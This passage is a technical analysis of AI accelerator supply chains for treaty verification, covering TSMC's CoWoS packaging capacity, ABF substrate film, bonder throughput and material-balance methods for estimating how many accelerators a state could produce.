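A packaging line connects finished memory stacks to a processor, and TSMC runs most of the lines that do this for AI accelerators. In July 2026 its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors that packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth", according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). TSMC's packaging capacity should be a good guide to the world's supply of accelerators if it limits that supply. But TSMC's lead doesn't depend on a machine that nobody else can buy, and many older chip plants could make the interposer itself.

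### Making a silicon interposer

A silicon interposer usually contains wires but no transistors. The plant starts with a blank 300-millimetre wafer and makes through-silicon vias (TSVs) much as a memory maker does. In some designs it also builds capacitors into the silicon, which steady the processor's voltage by holding charge close to it. It then adds the wiring in layers. For each layer, it deposits an insulating film, prints a pattern on it, etches trenches, fills them with copper and polishes the surface flat.

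In its 2022 annual report, TSMC describes this wiring as sub-micron, meaning that the wires are less than a micrometre wide. Old lithography machines can print such wires. The smallest feature a machine can print is roughly:

k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and k depends on the process. An old machine with 365-nanometre light, an aperture of 0.6 and a k of 0.5 can print features of about 300 nanometres. An interposer therefore doesn't need EUV machines or the immersion machines that SMIC uses for its 7-nanometre processors.

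According to AnandTech's *3DFabric*, manufacturers often build silicon interposers on a 65-nanometre or similar process. Chipmakers introduced that generation in the mid-2000s. Interposers don't need patterns as fine as the process can make, so its plants probably suit the work because they already handle 300-millimetre wafers and copper wiring.

Large interposers are harder to make because a lithography machine can print an area of at most 26 by 33 millimetres (858 square millimetres) in one exposure. To make a larger interposer, the plant uses a technique called stitching. It prints one part of the pattern, moves the wafer and prints the next part so that the edges overlap slightly. Designers widen the wires where they cross the seam to allow for misalignment. If a wire is 2 micrometres wide there, a misalignment of 0.1 micrometres still leaves 95 percent of its width in contact.

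In 2020 TSMC and Broadcom, an American chip designer, announced the first interposer as large as two fields, about 1,700 square millimetres (Casas, *TSMC Unveils World's Largest CoWoS Interposer*). TSMC's silicon interposers now reach 3.3 fields.

Larger interposers are more likely to contain a fatal defect. Suppose a plant produces an average of one such defect per 200 square centimetres of silicon, scattered at random. The share of good interposers is then e^(−area ÷ 200), with the area in square centimetres. About 87 percent of 2,700-square-millimetre interposers would work, but only about 55 percent of 12,000-square-millimetre ones.

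### Silicon, organic and bridged interposers

For interposers larger than 3.3 fields, TSMC recommends the organic CoWoS-R or the bridged CoWoS-L instead of the all-silicon CoWoS-S. TSMC gives these details:

| | CoWoS-S | CoWoS-R | CoWoS-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main material | Silicon | Polymer and copper | Moulded layer with silicon bridges |
| Finest wires | Under 1 µm | 2 µm wide, 2 µm apart | Under 1 µm, in the bridges |
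| Volume production since | 2012 | 2023 | 2024 |
| Size | Up to 3.3 fields | Can exceed 3.3 fields | 3.5 fields at first, now growing |

Organic wiring is coarser than silicon wiring, but it may still be fine enough for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). One wire and one gap take up 4 micrometres, so 2,750 wires fit along the 11-millimetre edge of an HBM4 stack. TSMC alternates signal wires with grounded ones to reduce interference, which leaves about 1,375 signals in each layer. Two layers could therefore carry one stack's 2,048 data lines. A real design also needs wires for commands and power, and has to keep signals clean at very high speeds. Even so, TSMC offers CoWoS-R for connecting HBM, so a state could make accelerators without silicon interposers.

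CoWoS-L needs silicon only for its bridges. If each bridge measured, say, 50 square millimetres, about 1,300 would fit on a wafer. A package with ten bridges would then use less than a hundredth of a wafer, while one of the largest CoWoS-S interposers uses about a sixteenth. TSMC can also use the same bridge in several products. An inspector who counted only wafers of full silicon interposers would miss accelerators such as AMD's MI455X, which uses CoWoS-L.

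### Estimates of capacity

The industry measures CoWoS capacity in 300-millimetre wafers a month, counting the wafers on which a line mounts chips. TSMC gives investors growth rates instead of wafer counts. TrendForce reported that in May 2026 TSMC forecast CoWoS capacity growth of more than 80 percent a year from 2022 to 2027. That compounds to at least a 19-fold increase, but nobody can convert it into wafers without a starting figure.

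TSMC's spending plans are just as hard to interpret. In July, the company expected to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, with 10 to 20 percent, or about $6 billion to $13 billion, going to packaging, testing, mask-making and other items together. When an analyst asked for packaging alone, Wei replied that the company moves money to whichever tools are the bottleneck, and that testers had recently been in short supply.

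The published CoWoS wafer counts all come from sources outside TSMC. TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024) reports a newspaper's forecast for the end of 2026. Zeng (2026), in *Foundry 2.0*, gives the research firm IDC's estimate. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) cites institutional investors, and Eastmoney's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026) cites equipment makers. The longest-range forecast comes from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), a digest of a Taiwanese news report.

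| Capacity | Wafers a month | Origin and date of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, end of 2026 | 90,000 | Newspaper, December 2024 |
| TSMC, 2026 target | 125,000 | Research firm, March 2026 |
| TSMC, 2026 | 120,000 to 140,000 | Investors, June 2026 |
| TSMC, end of 2026 | More than 130,000 | Equipment makers, July 2026 |
| Contractors' new capacity, 2026 | 50,000 to 60,000 | Investors, June 2026 |
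| TSMC, 2027 | About 200,000 | Equipment makers, July 2026 |
| TSMC, 2028 | 260,000 | News report, September 2026 |

The 2026 estimates for TSMC agree fairly well, though they may not be independent, since analysts, investors and journalists often talk to the same suppliers. The forecast for the end of 2026 rose by more than 40 percent in under two years. At least part of that rise reflected a real change in TSMC's plans, because the equipment makers said that the company had originally planned for 110,000 wafers and then expanded further. They considered the 2027 figure a minimum, and optimists in the market expected 240,000 to 260,000 wafers by the end of that year.

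Forecasts of shortages have been less reliable. In 2025 DIGITIMES thought a shortage of CoWoS capacity in 2026 was fairly unlikely. The investors cited in June 2026 estimated that demand was about 20 percent above supply and expected the gap to halve by the end of the year. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) found that capacity was still short in September. In October TSMC was reportedly considering a price increase of up to 20 percent, but hadn't confirmed it (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*).

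Multiplying a growing company's year-end monthly capacity by twelve also overstates what it can package during that year. If TSMC's capacity rose steadily from the 70,000 wafers a month that equipment makers reported for 2025 to 130,000 at the end of 2026, it could process about 1.2 million wafers in 2026. The year-end figure multiplied by twelve would be nearly 1.6 million.

Adding the contractors' capacity to TSMC's may count some wafers twice, because the contractors' total may include their capacity for mounting TSMC's assemblies on substrates. A treaty could avoid this by requiring each plant to declare separately how many wafers it can fill with chips and how many assemblies it can mount on substrates.

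### Packages per wafer

The number of accelerators per wafer depends on package size. A 300-millimetre wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, but square interposers leave gaps around its curved edge. The table assumes square interposers in a straight grid, with an unusable rim 3 millimetres wide. For 3.3 fields, it uses TSMC's own area, which is slightly less than 3.3 times 858 square millimetres. The other areas are exact multiples of 858 square millimetres.

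| Interposer | Area | Limit from area alone | Number that fit | Packages from 10,000 wafers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 fields | 2,700 mm² | 26 | 16 | 160,000 |
| 5.5 fields | 4,719 mm² | 14 | 9 | 90,000 |
| 9.5 fields | 8,151 mm² | 8 | 5 | 50,000 |
| 14 fields | 12,012 mm² | 5 | 2 | 20,000 |

A 5.5-field interposer is 68.7 millimetres wide, so a three-by-three block measures 206 millimetres on each side and 291 from corner to corner, which just fits within the wafer's usable diameter of 294 millimetres. A two-by-two block of 14-field interposers would measure 310 millimetres from corner to corner, so only two interposers fit. A plant that could cut rows out of line with each other would get ten 5.5-field interposers or three 14-field ones from a wafer. Long, narrow interposers would give different counts.

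TSMC is already producing 5.5-field packages, and its published roadmap includes a 14-field version for 2028, with about ten large compute dies and twenty HBM stacks (TSMC, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* lists a 9.5-field version for 2027. If enough customers moved to the larger sizes, TSMC could therefore double its wafer capacity and still ship fewer packages.

Fewer but larger packages can provide as much computing power, because each one holds more silicon. A limit on the number of accelerators would give manufacturers a reason to build bigger ones, so a treaty would work better if it counted compute dies and memory stacks. Large packages waste part of the wafer, however. A wafer can hold nine 5.5-field packages with up to twelve memory stacks each, or 108 stacks in total, but only two 14-field packages, with 40 stacks in total. This is one reason TSMC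 is developing packaging on rectangular panels.

### Tools that attach chips to the interposer

Packaging lines use two main kinds of bonder for this step. A flip-chip bonder turns each die face down and places it on the interposer wafer, and an oven then melts the solder. Large dies can warp in the oven and lift some of their bumps off the pads. A thermocompression (TC) bonder reduces this risk by holding each die flat, but it takes longer.

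Several companies sell these machines, including Besi and ASMPT. Hanmi, the leading supplier of bonders for HBM, is new to this work. In June 2026 it launched a flip-chip bonder for foundries and contract packaging firms (Wang, 2026, *Hanmi targets advanced packaging market with FC Bonder 3.5*). By October it was exhibiting five systems for large AI packages, according to Chiang.

Hanmi took its most important step in September, when its bonders entered the unnamed Taiwanese foundry's production line. 이 reports that no Korean machine of this kind had previously passed such a foundry's tests for mass production. TSMC is the obvious candidate, but the foundry could also be UMC, another Taiwanese company, which has been receiving packaging orders that TSMC can't handle. According to 이, customers now use such varied dies and substrates that one model of bonder can't serve them all. A register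 would therefore have to cover a growing list of models from several suppliers.

The order was for at least ten bonders. If each package has twelve pieces of silicon and nine packages fit on a wafer, the line has to place 108 pieces per wafer. A bonder that took 15 seconds per piece and ran for 600 hours a month could fill about 1,300 wafers a month. Ten bonders could fill about 13,000, or a tenth of TSMC's estimated capacity at the end of 2026. At 5 seconds per piece, they could fill nearly a third of it. These speeds are illustrative, but the rough calculation suggests that one order too small for compulsory disclosure could equip a substantial packaging line.

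### What TSMC's lead depends on

Koopmanschap and Barten list TSMC's dominance of CoWoS and ASML's monopoly on EUV machines among the reasons why monitoring chip production is feasible. They note that no alternative to TSMC has comparable scale or yield. Both positions help inspectors today, because one company's records cover most of the activity. TSMC's position would be easier to erode, because a rival packaging company can buy its bonders, etchers and grinders from the same toolmakers as TSMC, while a rival to ASML would have to develop a machine that nobody else has built.

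The contractors' expansion is good evidence that TSMC does not control an essential tool, since they could hardly have added 50,000 wafers a month in one year if it did. Equipment is in short supply (TrendForce, *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race*, 2026), but buyers can get it if they wait. Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026) gives lead times of at least seven to nine months.

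Competitors can eventually reduce TSMC's advantage in scale by spending money, but its skill is harder to buy. The silicon, resin and substrate in a package expand by different amounts when they heat up, and the strain grows with the size of the package. TSMC reports yields above 98 percent for its 5.5-field packages. In October Wei said that TSMC was mass-producing packages of five fields and that he thought no other company could, according to Wallstreetcn's *台积电法说会* (2026). He was speaking to investors and had reason to stress the company's lead, but his claim is consistent with the contractors' published plans.

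Poor yield is especially harmful when HBM is scarce. A manufacturer that starts 100 packages with eight HBM stacks each will lose 16 stacks at a yield of 98 percent and 240 at a yield of 70 percent. A commercial newcomer with a 70 percent yield might lose its customers. A government making accelerators in secret might accept the loss if it had enough memory, or it might choose smaller packages that are easier to assemble.

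Such a government would need far less capacity than TSMC has. At 16 packages per wafer, 300,000 accelerators a year would require about 1,600 wafers a month if every package worked. If half of them failed, the line would need about 3,100, or 2.4 percent of TSMC's estimated capacity. With twelve pieces of silicon in each package and 15 seconds to bond each piece, five bonders could handle that volume. A register of bonders would have to be almost complete to rule out a line that small.

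Interposer production is a weak indicator of how many accelerators a state could make in secret, because the state could make interposers at a 65-nanometre plant that also makes ordinary chips, or avoid silicon interposers altogether. Inspectors could learn much more at the packaging plants of TSMC and its contractors, where they could compare the processor dies and memory stacks that arrive with the finished packages that leave. Tool orders would help them anticipate expansion between annual declarations, because a plant that waits seven months for equipment has to order it well before it can expand.

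## ABF film and package substrates

A packaging plant needs one substrate for every accelerator it assembles, and it buys these substrates from specialised manufacturers. The insulation inside them, Ajinomoto build-up film (ABF), comes almost entirely from one company, so its supply is nearly as concentrated as that of EUV lithography machines. But substrate manufacturers use the film up, so inspectors would have to measure how much entered each factory and work out what became of it, rather than keep a register as they could for machines.

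### Building up a substrate

Board makers start with a core, a stiff sheet of glass cloth and resin with copper on both faces. They drill holes through it, plate the holes with copper and etch the first wiring. They then add layers to both faces, repeating the same steps for each pair of layers:

1. A vacuum press lays ABF over the wiring without trapping air, and heat hardens the film.
2. A laser drills holes through the film to the copper below. The smallest are about 40 micrometres across.
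3. Chemical baths clean resin out of the holes and coat the whole surface with a very thin layer of copper.
4. The plant covers the copper with a light-sensitive film, exposes it to the wiring pattern and washes it away wherever a wire should go.
5. Electroplating fills the gaps and the laser-drilled holes with copper. The plant then strips the light-sensitive film and etches away the thin copper between the wires.

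After the last layer, the plant adds a protective coating and tiny solder balls, cuts the panel into boards and tests them. The finest wires are about 9 micrometres wide, several times as wide as those on an interposer.

Board makers used to apply the insulation as a liquid ink. According to Ajinomoto's *Sprinting a marathon*, applying and drying the ink slowed production, and the ink picked up impurities. Ajinomoto, a food company, had been looking for uses for by-products of its seasonings when a processor maker asked it in 1996 to develop a film to replace the ink. Ajinomoto has sold ABF since 1999.

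A board for a laptop or desktop processor typically has 6 to 16 layers and measures 20 to 70 millimetres on each side. Boards for AI accelerators and other high-performance chips can have 26 layers and measure 120 millimetres on each side. They must be large enough to hold the interposer. They need more layers because wires from contacts near the middle must pass beneath those nearer the edge, and because the chips draw so much power that supplying it takes whole layers of copper.

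Film use rises with both size and layer count. A board 40 millimetres square with 8 layers of film contains about 0.013 square metres of it. A board 100 millimetres square with 20 layers contains 0.2 square metres, or about 16 times as much.

Large boards are also more likely to warp. Suppose a board expands by 10 millionths more than silicon for each degree Celsius. As the package cools by 200°C after soldering, the board beneath the edge of a 70-millimetre interposer would shrink inwards by 0.07 millimetres more than the silicon. Beneath the edge of a 20-millimetre processor, the difference would be only 0.02 millimetres. The strain bends the package and can crack its joints. Board makers reduce the strain with glass cloth that expands very little.

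### Film, glass cloth and finished boards

Ajinomoto has more than 95 percent of the market for build-up film, according to Quartr's *Ajinomoto (2802) Investor update summary* (2026). It makes the resin varnish itself and contracts out the other steps. TrendForce's *Ajinomoto Boosts Chip Materials Business With ¥1.2B Land Buy for 2032 Plant* (2026) reports that its electronic materials business, centred on ABF, had sales of 100.7 billion yen in the year to March 2026, up 31 percent.

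Film is probably the least scarce of the three products. In June 2026 Ajinomoto said it could meet demand through 2030, according to Digital Today's *Ajinomoto plans major capacity expansion as demand surges for ABF material*. It can raise output by adding shifts. In 2025 TrendForce relayed a report that Ajinomoto planned to increase capacity by 50 percent by 2030, and a further plant should open in 2032. But Ajinomoto has told board makers that it will charge 30 percent more from the third quarter of 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *Ajinomoto raises ABF substrate film prices 30%*. A company with so little competition can raise prices without a shortage. The increase also makes revenue a poor measure of deliveries, because sales could grow by 30 percent with no increase in shipments.

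The main competing film comes from the Japanese chemicals company Sekisui. GII's *ABF(味之素積層膜)*, a market report, relays Sekisui's claim that major board makers in Japan and Taiwan have adopted the film. Ajinomoto's market share implies that these companies use it in small quantities.

Low-expansion glass cloth is much scarcer. DIGITIMES's *AI驅動高階玻纖布需求 帶動台日業者擴產與第二梯隊供應商布局* (2026) finds that most of the usable supply still comes from the Japanese company Nittobo and a few others. A newcomer must have a special glass recipe, draw the molten glass into fibres, weave them into very thin cloth, and then win customers' approval. The Taiwanese companies Taiwan Glass, Nan Ya and Fulltech are trying to become second suppliers.

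Wang (2026), in *High-end fiberglass cloth supply tightens; shortages to persist through 2027*, expected low-expansion fiberglass cloth to remain among the scarcest kinds. In November Nittobo added 20 billion yen ($127 million) to its investment in T-Glass, its low-expansion cloth. It aims to reach 3.6 times its fiscal 2025 capacity by fiscal 2029, according to Li (2026), in *Nittobo's T-Glass supply crunch deepens despite 3.6-fold capacity expansion plan*. That is growth of about 38 percent a year. Building furnaces for the glass yarn is the slow part of the expansion, according to Sean (2026), in *What Does Nittobo Do?*.

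More companies make the finished boards. World output of ABF substrates was worth about $7.72 billion in 2025, and Taiwanese companies had 41.3 percent of the market, according to industry figures in the trade publication I-Connect007. *FC BGA Market 2025-2032*, a promotional summary of a market study, attributes about 74 percent of the 2023 market to five companies: Unimicron and Nan Ya PCB of Taiwan, Ibiden and Shinko of Japan, and AT&S of Austria.

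Buyers expect boards to stay scarce. *AI chip demand revives co-investment deals as ABF substrate capacity fills* (Wang, 2026) reports that NVIDIA, AMD and the largest cloud companies have reserved capacity through 2028 and want suppliers to start planning more for 2029 and 2030. *Semiconductors Stack* (Second Order by TKN, 2026), a newsletter, relays reports that NVIDIA and Tesla are paying for production lines at Samsung Electro-Mechanics, and says that board makers worry more about materials than about tools. Unimicron is trying to secure both glass fibre and equipment, according to *Unimicron's Japan Supply Race* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026). The long reservations could help a verifier because they record, years in advance, how many boards each chip company expects to need.

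### A material that plants use up

The machines installed in a plant show only how much it could make, which can be far more than it does make. Leading Interconnect Semiconductor Technology runs a substrate plant in Shenzhen. It is a subsidiary of the Taiwanese circuit-board maker Zhen Ding, which plans to list it in Hong Kong, according to I-Connect007's *Zhen Ding Board Approves Subsidiary Leading Technology's Hong Kong Listing Plan*. In 2025 the plant had enough machines to process 1.05 million panels but processed 727,000, so an output estimate based on the machines would have been 44 percent too high. In 2023, before mass production began, such an estimate would have been more than seven times actual output.

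Film deliveries should follow a plant's output much more closely than machine orders do. Uncured resin film hardens slowly even in cold storage, so a plant has little reason to buy far more than it will soon use. But deliveries give less warning, because film may arrive only weeks before the plant uses it.

Inspectors also have to convert film use into a number of boards, which can be tricky. Leading Interconnect sold about 123,000 finished panels of this type in 2025, a sixth of the number it processed. The gap is probably because the company counts a panel each time it goes through the film-laying stage, and each panel goes through several times. Inspectors could check the conversion by cutting open sample boards and counting the layers.

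Verifiers could track the vacuum presses that apply the film alongside the film itself. Eternal Precision Mechanics, a Taiwanese company, has 95 percent of the market for these presses, according to a DIGITIMES headline listed beside Wang (2026), *Ajinomoto's chip film faces supply test as AI demand climbs*. The company's sales records could show where capacity to apply film was growing, and film deliveries could show how much of that capacity plants were using.

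### The material balance

Nuclear inspectors check that nobody has diverted uranium by comparing what enters a plant with what leaves it and what remains. For film, the calculation would be:

film in good boards = opening stock + deliveries − closing stock − scrap

Scrap includes offcuts, expired film and the film inside rejected boards. Suppose a board maker's records for one year show the following:

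| | Film (square metres) |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 40,000 |
| Deliveries | + 300,000 |
| Closing stock | − 60,000 |
| Scrap | − 30,000 |
| **Film in good boards** | **250,000** |

If each accelerator board uses 0.2 square metres of film, the film would be enough for 1.25 million boards. This is an upper limit, because the plant may also make boards for laptops, game consoles, network switches or cars. The same film would be enough for more than 19 million of the small processor boards described above.

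Suppose the plant declares that it made 10 million of those small boards, which would account for 128,000 square metres of film and leave enough for 610,000 accelerator boards. If it made only 5 million, it could have used the other 64,000 square metres for 320,000 undeclared accelerator boards. Inspectors would therefore have to check sales of ordinary boards almost as carefully as those of accelerator boards. Exaggerating scrap by 10,000 square metres would hide only 50,000 accelerator boards, and inspectors could ask to see the rejects.

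Different grades of film could make the calculation easier. Ajinomoto develops film for each customer and works with chip companies on film for large AI boards. If those boards need their own grade, delivery records could separate most of their film from the rest. A state could still disguise the purpose of its purchases by using a better grade than necessary in ordinary boards, though this would be expensive.

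Stockpiles would be a problem mainly at the start of an agreement. A plant that hid 100,000 square metres of film before the first inspection could use it to make half a million accelerator boards, and the film would never appear in the balance. The film's limited shelf life reduces this risk, but finished boards keep for longer, so a state could stockpile those instead.

The film would also be easy to smuggle. A secret programme making 300,000 accelerators a year would need 60,000 square metres of film for good boards. If the film and its backing were 0.1 millimetres thick, it would take up 6 cubic metres, so one refrigerated lorry could carry a year's supply. Customs officers would be unlikely to find every roll, so a verifier would have to rely on Ajinomoto's production records. It would also need the contractors' records, because some film could go missing between the varnish plant and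 the customer.

### The five tests and the substitutes

| Test | ABF film | Low-expansion glass cloth | Finished boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Yes, for current designs | Yes, for the largest packages | Yes, one per accelerator |
| Use for AI chips | Partial; also PCs, consoles and networks | Partial; also other high-end boards | Often clear from size, design and buyer |
| Suppliers | Ajinomoto, over 95% | Nittobo and a few others | Five had about 74% in 2023 |
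| Followed after sale | By material balance | Difficult; it passes through laminate makers first | Can be counted one by one |
| Replacement time | Probably years for large boards | Probably several years | Short for China, with imported film |

Finished substrates would be the easiest to trace to accelerators. A packaging plant that received 100,000 substrates designed for one accelerator and shipped 80,000 packages would have to account for the other 20,000 as stock or failures. The film's supplier is better placed for tracking, but film takes a longer path to an accelerator, with more points where material could go missing from the records.

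All three have substitutes that a state could probably use, with some loss of performance. Sekisui's film is already on sale, and a plant without any suitable film could go back to liquid insulation, with coarser wiring and more defects. Ordinary glass cloth would work in smaller packages that strain the board less. Engineers could also split one large accelerator across several smaller packages, though the connections between them would be somewhat slower. Glass cores might eventually replace woven cloth, but manufacturers are still testing them.

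Commercial customers usually take two to four years to approve a new board for a high-performance processor. A government making accelerators in secret could accept less testing, at the risk of losing more packages after assembly.

China already makes large substrates. Leading Interconnect can mass-produce 24-layer substrates measuring 100 by 100 millimetres, and gmt8press describes Qunze Technology as the leader in mainland China's market for this type of substrate. But Leading Interconnect depends on Ajinomoto's film. Li (2026) suggests in *China's AI chip ambitions collide with Ajinomoto's 95% grip on ABF film* that materials like this can be as hard to replace as lithography machines. That may be true for the best substrates, but a state that accepted smaller packages and more failures could probably make do with a worse film much sooner than it could build an EUV machine.

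Events in China may soon provide evidence on this. In August 2026 Ajinomoto reportedly told customers in mainland China that it would cut their supply by 30 percent (James, 2026, *Ajinomoto reportedly cuts ABF chip packaging film supply to China by 30%*). China was then making less than 5 percent of the film it needed, and customers were still testing several domestic films. If Chinese board makers keep up their output over the next year, they must have had large stocks, bought film through other countries or found a domestic film that works.

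## From counts of tools to an estimate of accelerators

Each accelerator needs one substrate, so a count of finished substrates converts directly into a count of accelerators. To convert a count of thermocompression (TC) bonders, each of which joins millions of dies a year, inspectors need to know the bonders' speed and running time, the accelerator's design and the share of parts that fail. With plausible values for these, a single bonder could stack the memory for between 11,000 and 153,000 accelerators of the same design in a year.

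### The formula

The calculation has two steps:

bonds a year = bonders × bonds per hour × operating hours

accelerators a year = bonds a year ÷ bonds per stack ÷ stacks per accelerator × stack yield × package yield

A bond here means attaching one memory die to a stack, so a stack of twelve memory dies takes twelve bonds. Stack yield is the share of stacks that pass testing, and package yield is the share of finished accelerators that work. The estimate applies stack yield only once, however many stacks an accelerator has, because makers test the stacks before they are mounted.

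Suppose one bonder makes 500 bonds an hour and runs for 70 percent of the year, or 6,132 hours. The accelerator has eight stacks of twelve memory dies, like NVIDIA's Rubin:

500 × 6,132 = 3,066,000 bonds

3,066,000 ÷ 12 = 255,500 stacks

255,500 ÷ 8 ≈ 31,900 accelerators

That is the result before losses. If 89 percent of the stacks and 90 percent of the packages work, about 25,600 accelerators remain.

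### Ranges for each term

Published bonding speeds vary by a factor of two or more. Patel's *Advanced Packaging Part 3* (2022) gives 500 to 1,000 dies an hour for an advanced TC bonder. *TCB Process Options to Achieve the Lowest Cost* (2016), a presentation from the toolmaker Kulicke & Soffa, gives 900 to more than 1,100 for the main processes then in production. In its example of the film process, heating and cooling took 71 percent of each cycle. Picking up the film-coated dies at 150°C instead of 80°C reduced the temperature change and raised the speed of a two-headed machine from 1,236 bonds an hour to 1,726. The company aimed for 2,000 with film and 2,500 with a flux process.

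Newer machines aren't necessarily faster, because the work has become harder. Eitan's *Thermocompression Bonding with Active Oxide Removal*, a paper from the toolmaker ASMPT, describes placement accuracy improving from 2 micrometres to 0.8 for a sixteen-die stack. More heads can make up for slower bonding. DKSH's *HANMI*, a distributor's product page, lists Hanmi bonders with four heads and "quadruple" productivity. A range of 500 to 2,000 bonds an hour, with 1,000 as the central value, covers most of this evidence.

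The estimate assumes that bonders run for 70 percent of the 8,760 hours in a year and stop the rest of the time for maintenance, repairs, product changes and lack of work. Leading Interconnect's substrate plant in Shenzhen used 69 percent of its capacity in 2025, but it is a different kind of factory. A range of 50 to 90 percent seems reasonable, and a government in a hurry could keep its bonders near the top of it.

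The HBM4 standard allows 4 to 16 memory dies in a stack, according to Eitan. The most useful cases here are 8, 12 and 16. The number of stacks per accelerator varies more. One version of Huawei's Ascend 950DT has four, according to Epoch AI, a research group. SemiAnalysis counts six on NVIDIA's H100. NVIDIA's Rubin and Huawei's Ascend 910C have eight, and AMD's MI455X has twelve.

Accelerators also differ greatly in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA will produce 5.9 million accelerators in 2026, with the computing power of 23 million H100s, and that Huawei will produce 1.5 million, with the power of 880,000 H100s. On paper, the average NVIDIA accelerator therefore has the power of 3.9 H100s and the average Huawei one about 0.6. A treaty that limited computing power would need a final step to convert the number of accelerators into H100 equivalents.

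Yields are commercial secrets, so analysts usually assume them. The 89 percent stack yield used above comes from multiplying twelve bond yields of 99 percent. Patel and colleagues warn that this method is too optimistic for tall stacks, because small errors in flatness, harmless in a few layers, can add up and cause a failure. For package yield, Epoch AI uses 95 to 99 percent for accelerators on TSMC's silicon interposers and assumes 80 percent for Huawei's. AI Frontiers assumes 70 percent for accelerators with Chinese memory.

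### Low, central and high cases

With every term at its central value, one bonder supports about 51,000 accelerators a year. The last column below shows how much this result changes when one term varies and the others stay at their central values.

| Term | Low output | Central | High output | Accelerators per bonder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds per hour | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 26,000 to 102,000 |
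| Stacks per accelerator | 12 | 8 | 4 | 34,000 to 102,000 |
| Bonds per stack | 16 | 12 | 8 | 38,000 to 77,000 |
| Operating hours | 4,380 | 6,132 | 7,884 | 37,000 to 66,000 |
| Package yield | 70% | 90% | 98% | 40,000 to 56,000 |
| Stack yield | 70% | 89% | 95% | 40,000 to 55,000 |

The bonder would support 5,600 accelerators if every term took its low value and 459,000, or 82 times as many, if every term took its high value. Much of this gap comes from the accelerator's design, which inspectors could learn by opening one. Fixing the design at eight stacks of twelve dies narrows the range to between 11,000 and 153,000. Bonding speed, which varies fourfold, accounts for most of the remaining range.

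The remaining terms are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. If their errors are independent, they partly cancel. Combining them in the usual way, by adding the squares of their logarithms, gives an uncertainty of about a factor of 2.2 in either direction, or 23,000 to 112,000 accelerators per bonder. If inspectors also knew the bonding speed to within 10 percent, the range would shrink to between 35,000 and 75,000. Timing the machine for an hour would narrow the estimate more than knowing both yields exactly, as long as the operator didn't slow the machine down during the visit.

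### A test against 2025 sales

World sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) allow a rough test of the central case. Epoch AI puts the 2025 market at about $35 billion. At $15 a gigabyte, the price Epoch AI uses in its estimate of smuggled memory, that would buy 2.3 billion gigabytes, or about 780 million stacked dies at 3 gigabytes each.

The number of bonders is less certain. A market-report summary from MarketPublishers gives sales of 152 HBM bonders in 2024, and Hanmi's market-share figures imply that roughly 170 more were sold in the first nine months of 2025. Some older machines were also in use. If an average of 300 bonders were working during 2025, each placed about 2.6 million dies that ended up in stacks good enough to sell.

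The central case predicts 5.5 million, about twice as many. Even if every die had held only 2 gigabytes, as some older ones do, the 2025 figure would be 3.9 million. The first worked example, with 500 bonds an hour, gives 2.7 million after stack losses, which is much closer.

Bonders in 2025 either worked more slowly than 1,000 bonds an hour or spent much of the year idle. The sales figures don't show which, but the difference matters for a treaty because an idle bonder can start work immediately, while a slow one would need an upgrade to produce more. A forecast of next year's output should use the lower figure, but an estimate of what a state could produce if it broke an agreement should use the central case or a higher one.

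### The same calculation for interposers

For a packaging line, the formula is shorter:

accelerators a year = interposer wafers a year × packages per wafer × package yield

Suppose a country has 50 bonders and a packaging line that handles 10,000 wafers a month. In the central case, the bonders could supply memory for about 2.6 million accelerators a year. If nine large packages fit on a wafer and 90 percent of them work, the packaging line could finish only 972,000 accelerators a year. The country can't make more accelerators than its packaging line can finish, so the smaller figure is the estimate. Counting only the bonders would give an estimate more than 2.6 times as high.

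The same rule applies to processor dies, substrates and everything else an accelerator needs. The scarcest input sets the limit, and which input is scarcest can change within months. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon used 98 to 99 percent of TSMC's CoWoS capacity between October 2024 and March 2025. TSMC then expanded that capacity quickly, and their share fell to between 83 and 86 percent for the rest of 2025. Their share of the world's HBM rose from about 66 percent in 2024 to 90 percent in 2025. They used only about 10 percent of TSMC's advanced processor wafers in 2025, which supports the earlier finding that lithography capacity is a poor guide to the number of accelerators.

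Inspectors would also have to allow for delays. Epoch AI assumes that an accelerator ships about eight weeks after its memory stacks enter packaging. For Chinese memory, it allows five months from the start of a memory wafer to the finished accelerator. Most stacks bonded in November and December therefore go into the next year's accelerators, and customers can store stacks for much longer. Comparing one year's bonds with the same year's accelerators could make an honest producer appear to be hiding accelerators.

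### Checking a published estimate

In February 2026, AI Frontiers estimated that Chinese companies could produce about 7 million HBM "dies" that year, enough for about 600,000 accelerators. It assumed eight stacks per accelerator and a package yield of 70 percent:

7,000,000 ÷ 8 × 0.7 = 612,500

The calculation holds only if the 7 million "chips" are complete stacks. If they were single dies in stacks of eight, they would make 875,000 stacks, enough for only about 77,000 working accelerators. AI Frontiers probably meant stacks, since it also refers to stockpiled stacks as "chips", but anyone reusing the figure should check the unit.

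AI Frontiers also states that 13 million stockpiled stacks would be enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910C accelerators, which assumes eight stacks per accelerator and no losses in packaging. At the 70 percent yield that AI Frontiers uses for Chinese memory, the stockpile would be enough for 1.14 million, so its estimates for the stockpile and for Chinese memory can't be compared directly.

The stockpile figures match those of Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, who count 11.4 million stacks supplied directly by Samsung and the rest from other suppliers and routes. Epoch AI later worked out how much of this memory Huawei had left. It assumed that Huawei received 80 percent of the stacks and that 80 percent of its packages worked. In stacks, the calculation is:

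| | Stacks (millions) |
|---|---|
| Huawei's share of the 13 million | 10.4 |
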